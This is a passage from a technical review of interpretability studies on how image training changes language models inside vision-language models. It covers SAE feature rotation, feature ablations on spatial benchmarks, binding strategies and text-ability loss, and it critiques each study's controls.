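If a feature for "above" has a cosine of 0.99, its direction has hardly moved. At 0.7 it has rotated by about 45 degrees.

Naghashyar and colleagues tried the third step on all tokens, on image tokens only and on text tokens only. The text-only version left 0.5% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 3.2% for all tokens and 3.7% for image tokens. It also stayed closest to the base dictionary, while the other two rotated a lot in the early layers. They therefore used the text-only version, and so did MMDiff.

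That keeps the features comparable, but it limits the comparison to what happens at the words of the question, after attention has brought in information from the image. It leaves out the image tokens, where Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the circuits for pictures and for text. If image training built new circuitry for processing image patches, this method could miss it entirely.

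### What counts as an adapted feature

Both papers call a feature "adapted" if its cosine is in the lowest quarter and its "visual energy" is above a small threshold. Visual energy is the feature's mean squared activation while the VLM answers questions about images,

$$E_v(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_f^2\right]$$

where $h_f$ is the feature's activation. By this definition, about 5% of the dictionary is adapted in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B.

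The cosine rule always selects the most rotated quarter of the features, even if training barely moved any of them. The adapted share therefore can't exceed 25%, and it doesn't measure how much of each model image training changed. The differences between models come from the energy rule, which about a fifth of the selected features pass in LLaVA-MORE and about four-fifths pass in PaliGemma 2.

High visual energy also doesn't show that a feature responds to the image. Naghashyar and colleagues measured visual energy on text tokens, because their SAEs were trained on those. A feature that responds to the word "above" in a question therefore has high visual energy, even if the image has no effect on it.

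MMDiff, by Batra and colleagues, gives a more informative count. It compares each feature in PaliGemma 2's dictionary with every feature in the base dictionary, to see whether its closest match is still the feature it started from.

| Result for PaliGemma 2 | Share | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.41% | 410,709 |
| Rotated in place | 3.36% | 14,295 |
| Moved to a different feature's position | 0.00% | 0 |
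| Emergent, with no good match in the base dictionary | 0.23% | 971 |

The adapted set in this model has about 85,000 features, but the same team's matching classes all but 15,266 features in the whole dictionary as preserved. So at least four-fifths of the "adapted" features are also classed as preserved.

The 96% shouldn't be taken as a measure of reuse either. During the continued training, a feature's direction gets a gradient only when the feature is active:

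$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_f} \propto h_f\,(\hat{x} - x)$$

Here $x$ is the real activation and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. If $h_f$ is zero on every training example, the direction does not change. Batra and colleagues report that nearly half of all features have zero visual energy, so a large part of the dictionary could change little or not at all.

### Did the model change, or only the dictionary?

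Training an SAE involves some randomness, so its directions can change even when the model doesn't. To measure this, Batra and colleagues retrained PaliGemma 2's dictionaries in eight layers with a different random seed and data order. The cosine between the two versions of a feature averaged 0.93, and 84% of features were at 0.9 or above. A feature in PaliGemma 2 counts as adapted if its cosine with the base dictionary is below 0.881, a threshold uncomfortably close to the values that retraining alone produced.

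They don't measure quite the same thing, though. Suppose that each run starts from the base direction $b$ and drifts by an angle $\theta$ in a random direction of its own:

$$v_1 = b\cos\theta + n_1\sin\theta, \qquad v_2 = b\cos\theta + n_2\sin\theta$$

In PaliGemma 2's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ are almost perpendicular, so

$$v_1 \cdot v_2 \approx \cos^2\theta$$

A cosine of 0.93 between the runs then means a cosine of about 0.96 between each run and the base, or a rotation of 15 degrees. The cut-off of 0.881 is a rotation of 28 degrees, so random drift alone wouldn't put a typical feature in the adapted set, although it could help push some features past the cut-off. The ten spatial features that Batra and colleagues highlight are steadier than most, with an average cosine of 0.98 between the runs. If they have rotated, a second run would produce nearly the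 same rotation.

Even a repeatable rotation may not come from image training, because the data changed along with the model. The base SAEs were trained on ordinary text, and their training then continued on short questions about photographs. Continued training on only short questions might change an SAE's directions even if the model had stayed the same. Naghashyar and colleagues note that stage-wise diffing has been used to separate the effects of a changed model from those of changed data, but their own comparison changes both at once.

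As a control that takes little compute, one could continue training the base SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B's own activations for the same 50,000 questions, without the pictures, and measure how far each feature rotates. The rotation left after subtracting this baseline would be better evidence that the model changed, though some of it would still come from what the image adds to the input.

A rotated direction doesn't by itself show that the model learned a new computation. The cosine compares the direction that represents "above" in the residual stream before and after training on images. It doesn't measure which inputs activate the feature or how later layers use it. The same rotation could occur in a model that had strengthened an existing link between "above" and "on top of" and in one that had learned to compare the heights of two objects in a picture.

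### What the VLM loses without its spatial features

The causal tests are more impressive than the cosine similarities. To find features for spatial relations, both papers search the adapted set for features that are active on a larger share of tokens when the question is spatial. They then replace the questions with neutral prompts and keep only the features that are still active. This leaves 711 features in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 in PaliGemma 2.

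To test a feature, Batra and colleagues remove its direction $v$ from the activations $y$ at every text token:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^\top v)\,v$$

They do this in every layer, after the attention block, after the MLP and at the layer's output, so that the model can't restore the direction. The test questions come from VSR, a benchmark of true-or-false statements about the positions of things in a picture. They test each feature on the relation it seems to represent. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

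| VLM | Features listed | Average change on VSR | Range on VSR | Change on general questions (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 10 | −10.1 | −15.5 to −6.4 | −0.8 to −0.1 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 10 | −12.3 | −30.6 to −6.9 | −1.0 to +0.8 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | −14.6 | −17.1 to −12.3 | At most 1.5 either way |

These are large effects for single directions, and the models' general ability barely changes. But they come from the top of a ranked list, so the average effect over all 711 or 1,400 features would probably be smaller. The LLaVA-MORE results largely repeat those of the earlier paper, so they don't count as a second confirmation.

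Removing each of ten randomly chosen features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 gives an average change of −0.5 points, and the largest drop is 2.0 points. Removing just any direction therefore does not cause the damage. But the random features are no more active on spatial questions than on others, and some may be barely active on them, so removing those could have no effect. A comparison of selection rules in PaliGemma 2 is more useful.

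| How the features were chosen | Change on VSR | Change on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| More active on spatial questions, and still active with neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions, and adapted | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All three requirements | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Batra and colleagues conclude that the adapted-feature rule is needed to find features that affect answers to spatial questions without damaging everything else. The rule clearly helps as a filter, possibly because it excludes features the model uses all the time, which may be the least likely to rotate.

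To test for new circuitry, the table also needs a row for features that are specific to spatial questions, can be removed without lowering general accuracy, and have not rotated. If removing those features also lowered spatial accuracy by 12 points, PaliGemma 2's grasp of spatial relations would depend as much on unchanged features as on changed ones. Without that row, the results show that some rotated features matter, but not that they matter because they rotated.

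The team also trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from random starting weights. They ranked its features by how much more active they were on spatial questions. The top ten were all in layer 5 and active on every VSR example, and removing them had almost no effect, with an average change of +0.2 points. Batra and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary SAE training can't recover the features that matter. It looks more like a failure of the ranking, because a feature that is active on every example can't be specific to "above" or "behind", and better candidates may have been ranked lower.

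The two papers print the same control figures for LLaVA-MORE but describe them differently, so at least one description needs correcting. The earlier paper describes them as the effect of removing random features from the same layer, while MMDiff describes them as the effect of removing the chosen feature when the statements describe non-spatial relations, such as "wears" or "holds".

The earlier description fits the numbers better. The change of −0.88 for "above" corresponds to 3 of that relation's 341 examples, and the change of +1.08 for "below" corresponds to 3 of its 277. PaliGemma 2's control figures all fit a single set of about 455 examples, as expected for a common set of non-spatial statements. So the evidence that removal leaves non-spatial relations intact probably holds for PaliGemma 2 but doesn't cover LLaVA-MORE.

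### Features for spatial relations, or for the words?

A VSR statement contains the relation in words. To judge "The cat is above the table", the model has to understand "above" as well as look at the picture. The feature is removed only at text tokens, so it may represent the meaning of that word. Without it, the model would not know what the statement claims, and its accuracy on "above" would fall, while questions about colours or what someone is wearing would be unaffected. The results show this pattern, so a feature that a text model would also have could explain them.

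Batra and colleagues have some evidence against this. In PaliGemma 2, they kept each example's text, changed the image, and measured how much the features' activation fell.

| Features | Another image from the same set | Plain grey image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Reading text in images | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

They point out that activation falls in every case, so the features depend on image content. The spatial features depend on it only slightly, since they keep about 92% of their activation when the image is a plain grey rectangle. Nearly all of their activation must therefore come from the words.

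The neutral prompts were meant to exclude features that respond only to words, but they are a weak filter. A feature passes if it remains active on even one of the five prompts, and one of them is "Explain the relative positioning of objects without naming directions." A feature for spatial language in general could respond to that prompt. The list of PaliGemma 2's top spatial features also includes one for "consists of", which is a phrase that appears in statements, not a spatial relation.

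The small part of the activation that depends on the image could still determine the answer. If "above" is slightly more active when the cat really is above the table, later layers might use that difference. One could test this by holding the feature's activation at its value with a grey image, which would keep the activation due to the word but remove the part due to the picture. If accuracy fell by nearly as much as it does when the whole direction is deleted, the feature would be carrying visual information.

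A simple test of reuse would be to remove the same direction from Gemma-2-2B, the text model PaliGemma 2 was built from, while it reads "The lamp hangs above the desk" and is then asked which object is higher. If the model started to fail, it would already have been using that direction for this task in text.

The features for reading text in images (OCR) are better candidates for being driven by vision. Removing each of the top five OCR features in PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy on the kind of text it seemed to represent by 10 to 28 points, with an average of 16.9, while accuracy on general question answering changed by at most 1.6 points. Replacing the image with a grey one removes over a third of these features' activation, so the image contributes more here than it does for spatial relations.

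But a feature can respond to images without being new. Once a model has recognized that a sign reads "STOP", it can process the word with the components it already uses for "stop" in text. Li and colleagues found that most of the attention heads that locate a sentence in a document also locate a picture of that sentence. An OCR feature could be where information from the image enters these existing components.

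### PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning

The main evidence that training builds new circuitry comes from Batra and colleagues, who run the spatial test on a pretrained checkpoint of PaliGemma 2 (pt-448) and an instruction-tuned one (mix-448). They remove the same ten directions from each and measure the change in accuracy on the matching VSR relation.

| Relation | Change in pt-448 (earlier) | Change in mix-448 (later) |
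|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.08 | −30.62 |
| Close to | −7.53 | −18.28 |
| Touching | −4.84 | −12.10 |
| Consists of | −2.86 | −11.43 |
| Ahead of | −10.26 | −10.26 |
| Left or right of | −4.64 | −9.60 |
| In, inside or on | −2.09 | −8.63 |
| Behind | +1.55 | −8.04 |
| Across | −2.08 | −7.58 |
| Facing | +3.27 | −6.86 |
| Average | −3.2 | −12.3 |

The average loss is nearly four times as large in the later checkpoint, or about three times as large without "right side of", which has by far the biggest increase. For "behind" and "facing", removing the feature slightly helped the earlier checkpoint and hurt the later one. Batra and colleagues infer that multimodal training introduced these two behaviours. They conclude more broadly that PaliGemma 2's mid-layer spatial features are mostly acquired in multimodal fine-tuning "rather than inherited from the base LM".

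That would be a claim, or close to one, that training builds new circuitry if pt-448 were the base language model, but pt-448 has already been trained on images. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Susano Pinto et al., 2024) describes joining an image encoder to a text-only Gemma 2 model, then training the combined model on 1 billion multimodal examples with no parameters frozen. A further stage trains it on 50 million examples with images 448 pixels wide. The recipe comes from the original *PaliGemma* (2024), which also freezes nothing during the 1-billion-example stage.

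So pt-448 had already trained on more than a billion examples, with every weight in its language model free to change. The tasks included captioning, answering questions, reading text and object detection, in which the model writes out an object's location in the picture. This makes it a poor stand-in for a model that has not been trained on images.

The comparison is between two stages of multimodal training, so it can't distinguish between what PaliGemma 2 learned from text and what it learned from its first billion images. The middle column of the table shows that eight of the ten directions were already in use before instruction tuning. Increased reliance on a direction that already matters looks like what this report calls retuning.

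There are also reasons to doubt the size of the increase:

- The features were selected on the later model. Batra and colleagues fitted the dictionary to it, looked for spatial features in it and listed those whose removal hurt it most. If the two checkpoints relied on spatial features equally, the ten that happened to score highest in one would still tend to score lower in the other. Choosing ten features on pt-448 and testing them on mix-448 would show how much of the difference comes from this.
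- The earlier checkpoint may have had less accuracy to lose. Guessing gets about 50% on true-or-false statements if the two answers are equally common, so a model that scores 55% can't lose much more than 5 points. Batra and colleagues report the changes but not the accuracy from which each checkpoint started. Steiner and colleagues describe the pretrained models as designed for fine-tuning, and the VSR scores they report, 74.8% and 81.6% for the smallest model on two test splits, come after fine-tuning on the task.
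- Some of the sets are small. The changes for "ahead of" match 4 examples out of 39, and those for "consists of" match 1 and 4 out of 35. If those are the real sizes, the fourfold increase for "consists of" is a matter of three answers.

The two sign reversals are weak evidence for the same reasons. Removing random features changed the later model's accuracy by between −2.0 and +1.0 points, so the +1.55 for "behind" may mean only that the feature made no difference to the earlier model. The +3.27 for "facing" is harder to dismiss as noise, but it could have arisen if, for example, the checkpoint answered "true" too often and removing the feature happened to reduce that bias.

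A steering experiment gives a hint about what the pretrained model could already do. Batra and colleagues computed the average difference between the later model's activations for true and false VSR captions, then added it to the pretrained model's activations in several layers. They also added the direction of one spatial feature. Accuracy on the ten relations rose by an average of 12.6 points without any change to the pretrained model's weights. Accuracy on "ahead of" rose by 30.8 points, so it can't have started above about 69%.

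This may mean that the earlier weights already had much of the needed ability but were poorly set up to use it, which would be further evidence for retuning. But the added vectors are the same for true and false statements, so they can't supply the answer to any particular one, and part of the gain may come from correcting a preference for one answer. The spatial directions also contributed little by themselves: adding one raised accuracy by 2.6 points, and adding all ten raised it by 3.7.

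*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) extracts vectors by running text through the language model as it was before image training. Adding these vectors to the VLM changes how it responds to pictures and can improve its visual understanding. The categories tested include spatial relations, so the base model must have had directions related to spatial language that still have an effect after image training. These may or may not be the directions that MMDiff found, but comparing the two sets of vectors would be easy.

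### Can the new concepts be recovered from the old ones?

If training only moves existing concepts around, it should be possible to start from the old ones and arrive at the new ones. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, take this approach. They map a model's hidden states to concepts that people can interpret in both pictures and words, compare the concepts before and after fine-tuning, and ask how far a shift of the original concepts can recover the changed ones. In symbols, they want to know whether

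$$u_{\text{tuned}} \approx u_{\text{original}} + s$$

where $u$ is a concept's direction and $s$ is a shift vector.

The idea is appealing because it measures something that the other studies leave vague. If a simple shift recovers a concept almost completely, there is less reason to suspect that training built the concept from nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on how one obtains $s$. Some vector connects any two directions, even those of unrelated concepts, so a shift computed from the same concept it is meant to recover proves very little. A shift estimated on one set of images would be more convincing if it recovered the concept on another set, and more convincing still if it also worked for several concepts.

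Khayatan and colleagues also study what happens when a model specialises in a new multimodal task. As with PaliGemma 2's two checkpoints, the original model had already learned to process images. The same analysis could be run on Llama-3.1-8B and LLaVA-MORE, using text positions as Naghashyar and colleagues did.

### Where construction could still be hiding

Nobody has closely examined the features in these papers that are the best candidates for new circuitry. Batra and colleagues found 971 such features in PaliGemma 2, which they call emergent because no feature in the base model's dictionary points in nearly the same direction. The spatial features in their experiments come from a different group, whose directions rotated but which still match their original versions best. By the team's own matching, then, the features behind the strongest results can be traced to features in the base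 model.

The 971 features would need careful testing, because the base model's SAE may have missed some of them and others may be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues studied the crosscoder, a related method that trains one dictionary on two models at once. They found that features exclusive to one model tended to respond to many unrelated things and to be active much of the time. A list of emergent features could therefore consist largely of directions with no clear meaning, and a researcher would have to show that a feature does something for vision before asking whether it is new.

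The attention heads may be easier to test. Naghashyar and colleagues used a gradient estimate to find which heads in LLaVA-MORE activate the spatial features when the model is given a real image instead of an average one. A few heads in the middle layers recur. For example, heads 1 and 18 in layer 13 rank near the top for both "in front of" and "at the back of", and head 1 attends to the relevant part of the picture when the question is about what is on top of something.

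The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, is available, so researchers could restore these heads' original weights. If accuracy on spatial questions dropped, they could then give Llama-3.1-8B a written description of a scene and check whether the same heads attend to the object named in the question.

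## Does training on images change how the model handles text?

A feature can rotate without changing the model's behavior, so comparing answers to written questions is a more direct test of what image training changed. If the training had changed only how the model handles images, a VLM would answer every written question exactly as its base model does. Text also allows a fairer comparison than pictures, because both models can take the same text as input without a connector.

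A frozen language model handles text the same way after image training because its weights don't change. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), for example, reports no loss on text during the stage that trained only the connector. If a tuned model's answers to text-only prompts change, image training must have altered weights that text also uses, so it did more than add visual circuitry in an unused part of the network. The altered weights may not help with images, though, and unchanged answers would not rule out new circuitry that is active only when there is a picture.

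### VLMs that retrieve better from text

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing to Generalize* that some VLMs do better on text than the language models they are based on. They tested three generations of Qwen with long lists of made-up facts. In direct retrieval, the list says where each person lives ("Mary lives in Paris") and the question asks for one person's city. In indirect retrieval, a second list says which food each person likes, and the question asks where the person who likes oranges lives, so the model has to find the person before the city.

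The text models score 93.5% to 99.0% on direct retrieval, averaged over lists of up to 400 facts, and the VLMs score 0.2 to 1.7 points higher. Indirect retrieval leaves more room for improvement, and Qwen3-VL scores 63.5% on it, compared with 48.2% for Qwen3.

### Matching positions or matching contents

To explain the gain, Buzeta and colleagues looked at binding, which is how a model keeps track of what belongs with what. For example, a prompt might list a blue square, a red circle and a green triangle, assign an item to each shape, and then ask which item goes with red.

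With positional binding, the model records that red and the circle are both in the second pair, then selects the item whose shape has the matching position, so no token needs to represent a red circle. With symbolic binding, the token for "circle" picks up the colour "red" from the word before it, and the model selects the item whose shape is red. Positional binding works well on short lists, but a model trained on only eight pairs may have no reliable way to represent "the twentieth pair". Symbolic binding doesn't depend on the length of the list.

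Activation patching can tell the two apart. Buzeta and colleagues use a version called an interchange intervention, with two prompts chosen so that the strategies predict different answers. For example, a second prompt could list a green triangle, a red circle and a blue square, and ask about blue, which is now third. The researchers would copy the activations from one layer of this run into the run on the original prompt and see which item the model names:

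- If it names the triangle's item, the copied activations carried "third", because the triangle is third in the original list.
- If it names the square's item, they carried "blue" or "square".
- If it still names the circle's item, the copy had no effect.

They repeat this at every layer. Late layers may already hold the finished answer, so the layer that reveals the strategy is the first one where copying has a clear effect.

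### A small model that switches strategy

Buzeta and colleagues then trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on the shapes task. The model is tiny, with vectors of 128 numbers and a vocabulary of about 1,000 tokens. When trained only on text with up to eight objects, it scored perfectly on lists of that length but averaged 37.2% on longer lists of up to 32 objects.

The researchers continued training the model, replacing the written list with pictures of the coloured shapes, which passed through a frozen image encoder and a trained connector. They then trained it on a mix of 20% picture tasks and 80% text tasks, and finished with text alone to restore the full vocabulary. The model still saw no more than eight objects at a time, yet its score on longer written lists rose to 69.5%.

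A picture takes up far more positions than a short list, about 196 with two of the three encoders the researchers tried. Practice with long sequences alone might therefore explain the improvement. To test this, they inserted 100 meaningless tokens between the pairs in the written lists.

| Training | Accuracy on lists longer than eight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% | 4.0 |
| Text, with noise tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 |
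| Text and images | 69.5% | 3.3 |
| Text and images, with noise tokens | 83.6% | 2.1 |

The intervention results match these scores. The text-only model relies almost entirely on positional binding, and noise tokens add only a little symbolic binding. The image-trained models rely mainly on symbolic binding, whichever encoder they use.

The researchers also blocked attention between chosen pairs of tokens and found that the text-only model depended on links that look up and copy positions. The image-trained models also needed the link from each shape back to its colour. Linear probes could recover the colour from the shape's token in the image-trained models but not in the text-only ones. Some image-trained models then search for the item by colour, while others first find the shape and search by that. Which method develops depends on the encoder and the random seed.

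### Did the images cause the switch?

Buzeta and colleagues suggest that pictures make the positional shortcut useless. A red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its location doesn't indicate which item it goes with. The model has to match by content, and it continues to do so when processing text again.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the order of the pairs in the written lists was random too. With the positional strategy, the model handles random order by looking up where red is and where the circle is, then checking that the two positions match. In principle, it could do the same with image patches, since the red patches and the circular patches are in the same place. However, a shape may cover several patches and so have no single position to copy. The encoder can also put colour and shape into the same vector, so the connector may pass the model a "red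 circle" that is already bound. Placing each shape in a fixed grid cell would help to test the explanation. If the model still switched to symbolic binding, the shapes' arbitrary locations couldn't be the reason.

The controls are also weaker than they look. The gap between noise training and image training is 12 points, or about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. The image-trained model had also already been through noise training to prepare it for long image sequences. The better comparison is between the two models that finished training on noise tokens, which scored 57.5% and 83.6%. That gap is about 3.7 standard errors, so something in the image pipeline clearly helped.

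An extra written task, rather than the images, may have caused the model to switch to symbolic binding. Buzeta and colleagues trained the model on this task, which they call feature grounding, before showing it any pictures. The model reads the list of pairs and must name the shape that goes with a colour, or the colour that goes with a shape. This directly rewards it for connecting "red" with "circle", the first step of symbolic binding. They report no model that had the noise tokens and this extra task but never saw a picture. Training one would take little extra compute, and if it also switched to symbolic binding, the paper's main explanation would fail.

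In the small model, training could have built new circuitry, since probes and interventions found no sign of symbolic binding in the text-only version. That search was unusually thorough because the model's inputs all have nearly the same form. But the noise-trained version came between the text-only and image-trained versions, and it already showed some symbolic binding. So even if training built the new strategy, this experiment can't establish that the images were responsible.

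### Qwen already used both strategies

The case that training on images builds new circuitry is much weaker in full-sized models. Buzeta and colleagues ran interchange interventions on the three Qwen pairs and divided the symbolic effect by the positional effect at the layer where copying mattered most.

| Generation | Indirect retrieval, text model | Indirect retrieval, VLM | Symbolic-to-positional ratio, text model | Ratio, VLM | Increase in ratio |
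|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6% | 30.8% | 1.383 | 1.499 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% | 1.218 | 1.282 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3 | 48.2% | 63.5% | 1.819 | 2.463 | 0.644 |

The ratio is above 1 in every text model, so symbolic binding was already the stronger of the two strategies before image training. Ordinary text is far less regular than lists of coloured shapes, which may be why models trained on it don't rely only on counting positions. Within each generation, the most influential layer is also the same in the text model and the VLM. Image training therefore retuned two existing strategies by shifting the balance between them.

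Buzeta and colleagues also trained probes on the Qwen models and decoded colours at the shape tokens more easily in the VLMs than in the text models. They conclude that the text models rely on positional heuristics, but this is hard to reconcile with their own ratios.

The shift may not explain the better retrieval either. That explanation fits Qwen3, where both the ratio and the accuracy rise sharply, but not the other two generations. Qwen2's ratio rises nearly twice as much as Qwen2.5's, but its accuracy rises by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error, while Qwen2.5's rises by 5.4. The ratios have no error bars, so their smaller increases may be noise.

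The Qwen pairs also don't isolate the effect of images. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, compare many of the same models and warn that the text model in each pair may not be the VLM's direct predecessor. They describe Qwen3-VL's later training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and either could change how it handles written lists. Some of the differences they measured are hard to attribute to images. For example, Qwen3-VL-2B scores 27.5 points higher than Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of written school mathematics problems. That looks more like the effect of extra training on text, or of a change in how the models present their answers.

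They also found that Qwen3-VL-8B scores 0.2 points below Qwen3-8B on RULER, a broader benchmark of long-context tasks. The two results are compatible if the retrieval gain is specific to two-step lookups, but they don't support the idea that training on images makes a model better with long texts in general.

### What the same training damages

Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, tested LLaVA models on eight written benchmarks. They extracted each model's language weights and ran them as an ordinary text model. LLaVA-1.6 has one version built on Vicuna and another on Mistral, so comparing them shows how much the base model matters. Scores are percentages.

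| Benchmark | Mistral | LLaVA-1.6 from Mistral | Vicuna | LLaVA-1.6 from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.5 | 32.8 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 66.0 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 35.6 | 31.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.3 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 73.7 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
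| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 46.1 | 44.6 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.0 | 57.8 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 66.8 | 72.2 | 59.9 | 69.6 |

The Mistral version gets worse at everything except CommonsenseQA, while the Vicuna version mostly improves. Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that stronger language models may lose more ability, but two base models are too few to establish a trend. Both versions get worse at mathematics, as does the older LLaVA-1.5.

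They think the gain on CommonsenseQA comes from knowledge that pictures can supply. To check, they took 60 questions that a VLM answered correctly and its base model didn't, such as where cars usually travel at very high speeds. They judged that a picture could convey the relevant knowledge for 60% of them. This is weak support without the same count for questions that didn't improve, because everyday knowledge is often about visible things. The VLMs may also have become better at answering short questions of this type.

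More recent models show a clearer pattern. Choi and colleagues found that losses are concentrated in tasks that require a precise form of answer, mainly IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The table shows how each VLM differs from its text-only counterpart, in percentage points.

| VLM | Compared with | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU | RULER | MBPP (coding) |
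|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | −5.4 | −2.1 | +1.6 | −0.2 | +7.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | −1.8 | −1.5 | +3.0 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | −9.6 | −14.3 | −2.1 | +0.3 | +14.2 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B | −8.9 | −12.5 | +3.0 | +0.6 | +21.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | −7.9 | −11.9 | −2.3 | −6.0 | −4.4 |

Judging by MMLU, models keep their knowledge after training on images, but they often lose the ability to follow rules about output. One VLM was told to use the phrase "My answer is maybe" but wrote only "My answer". This makes a drop on GSM8K ambiguous. The scorer has to find the final number in a written solution, so a model could solve as many problems as before and still score lower because of how it presents the answers.

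Choi and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, which released models can't provide. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B for the same number of steps with the same settings, one on LLaVA's image instructions and the other on text-only instructions. The IFEval score fell from 59.9% to 43.6% in the image-trained copy and to 55.8% in the text-trained one. Further training on text therefore also caused about four of the sixteen points of loss seen with image training.

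The remaining twelve points may not be due to the images, since the two datasets also differ in their instructions and answers. If few of LLaVA's instructions require a particular format, a model trained on them could get worse at producing one. Training a third copy on the LLaVA conversations, with written captions in place of the images, would separate the effect of the images from that of the text.

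### A possible mechanism in the attention heads

When no earlier token is especially relevant, many attention heads put most of their attention on the start of the prompt, a pattern called an attention sink. Choi and colleagues propose that image training weakens this sink by retuning the weights that compute queries and keys, so that attention spreads over irrelevant tokens and disrupts the tracking of exact words.

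They measure how strongly the *text* model concentrates its attention, before any training on images:

$$S = \mathrm{median}\;\log\frac{a_{\text{sink}}}{1-a_{\text{sink}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{sink}}$ is the share of a head's attention on the position it attends to most, and the median covers heads and positions in roughly the last ten layers. If a typical head puts 90% of its attention there, $S$ is about 2.2, and at 50% $S$ is zero. Models with a higher $S$ lost less on IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across six pairs and 0.88 across 17.

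The strength of the base model's sink predicts the damage well, but the team's own 3B experiment casts doubt on a weakening sink as the cause. The image-trained copy lost 23 points on IFEval in the first 1,000 steps, while its sink became slightly stronger ($S$ rose from 0.41 to 0.54). The sink later weakened to 0.20, but IFEval recovered by about seven points. The weakening can't have caused a loss that came before it. A strong sink in the base model may instead be a sign of some other property that protects the model.

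Another of their experiments suggests that image training changes weights quite selectively. They added random noise to each weight matrix in Qwen2.5-7B, scaled to match the size of the difference between that matrix and its counterpart in Qwen2.5-VL. The model's IFEval score fell by 61 points, compared with 9.6 for Qwen2.5-VL. Image training had changed the weights by the same amount, but in directions that preserved most of what the model does with text.

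### Putting the old weights back

If an ability returns easily, training probably disrupted the mechanism behind it without destroying it. Ratzlaff and colleagues tested this by weight merging, which involves no further training. They moved the weights that differed most between Mistral and its LLaVA version part of the way back to their Mistral values. The last column, MME perception, is a score out of 2,000, and the other columns are percentages.

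| Distance moved back | GSM8K | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA | GQA (images) | MMBench (images) | MME perception (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 59.7 | 72.2 | 55.1 | 40.6 | 1,511 |
| 5% | 40.0 | 61.6 | 74.0 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 1,490 |
| 10% | 43.1 | 64.2 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 1,421 |
| 50% | 40.8 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 14.1 | 46.3 | 1,080 |
| 95% | 39.0 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 958 |

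Moving the model's weights just 10% of the way back to Mistral's restores all the lost accuracy on GSM8K and about 70% of the loss on HellaSwag, while the model still answers questions about images. Moving them all the way back would restore Mistral's text ability however badly image training had damaged it, but so small a step would be unlikely to restore the machinery for mathematics if it had been overwritten. The gain on CommonsenseQA also survives, so most of the text loss wasn't necessary for what the model had gained.

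Merging restores only some of the lost text performance. Merging at 10% doesn't improve reading comprehension, and merging LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna by the same amount recovers less than a third of the loss on GSM8K. The MMBench score also rises from 40.6% to 66.3%, which is too large a jump to come mainly from better image recognition. It suggests that the merged model got better at giving answers in the expected form, which may also explain some of the recovery on text.

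The bottom row is close to the test that most studies of VLMs leave out. At 95%, the language model is almost Mistral again, but it still receives images through LLaVA's encoder and connector. It scores zero on GQA, so with that connector, the model needs the weight changes from image training to do the task. Mistral may still have had the circuitry, since LLaVA's connector may suit only the changed weights. A score of exactly zero also suggests that the model couldn't answer in the required form, especially as it gets 37.1% on MMBench.

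Choi and colleagues had much less success with newer models. They tried seven ways of merging Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL with their text-only counterparts, and none restored Qwen2.5-VL's performance on IFEval. All but the two mildest, a 5% admixture and a plain average, did substantial further damage. Longer training on images may have overwritten what the model needed to follow instructions. But if Qwen2.5-VL wasn't trained directly from Qwen2.5-7B, merging moves its weights towards a related model rather than their starting point, so the failure to recover is weak evidence about what image training destroyed.

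Developers more often try to prevent the loss by mixing text examples into the image training. According to Choi and colleagues, earlier studies found that this closed part of the gap but left less room for images in the training data. These results are weaker evidence about overwriting than the results of a small merge, because a model trained on text throughout may never lose the old mechanism, and one trained on text again afterwards may build a replacement.

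In the 3B experiment, the image-trained copy's IFEval score fell to a low of 34.2% at step 3,000, then rose by more than nine points by step 10,000, although its training data hadn't changed. Much of the early loss therefore looks temporary.

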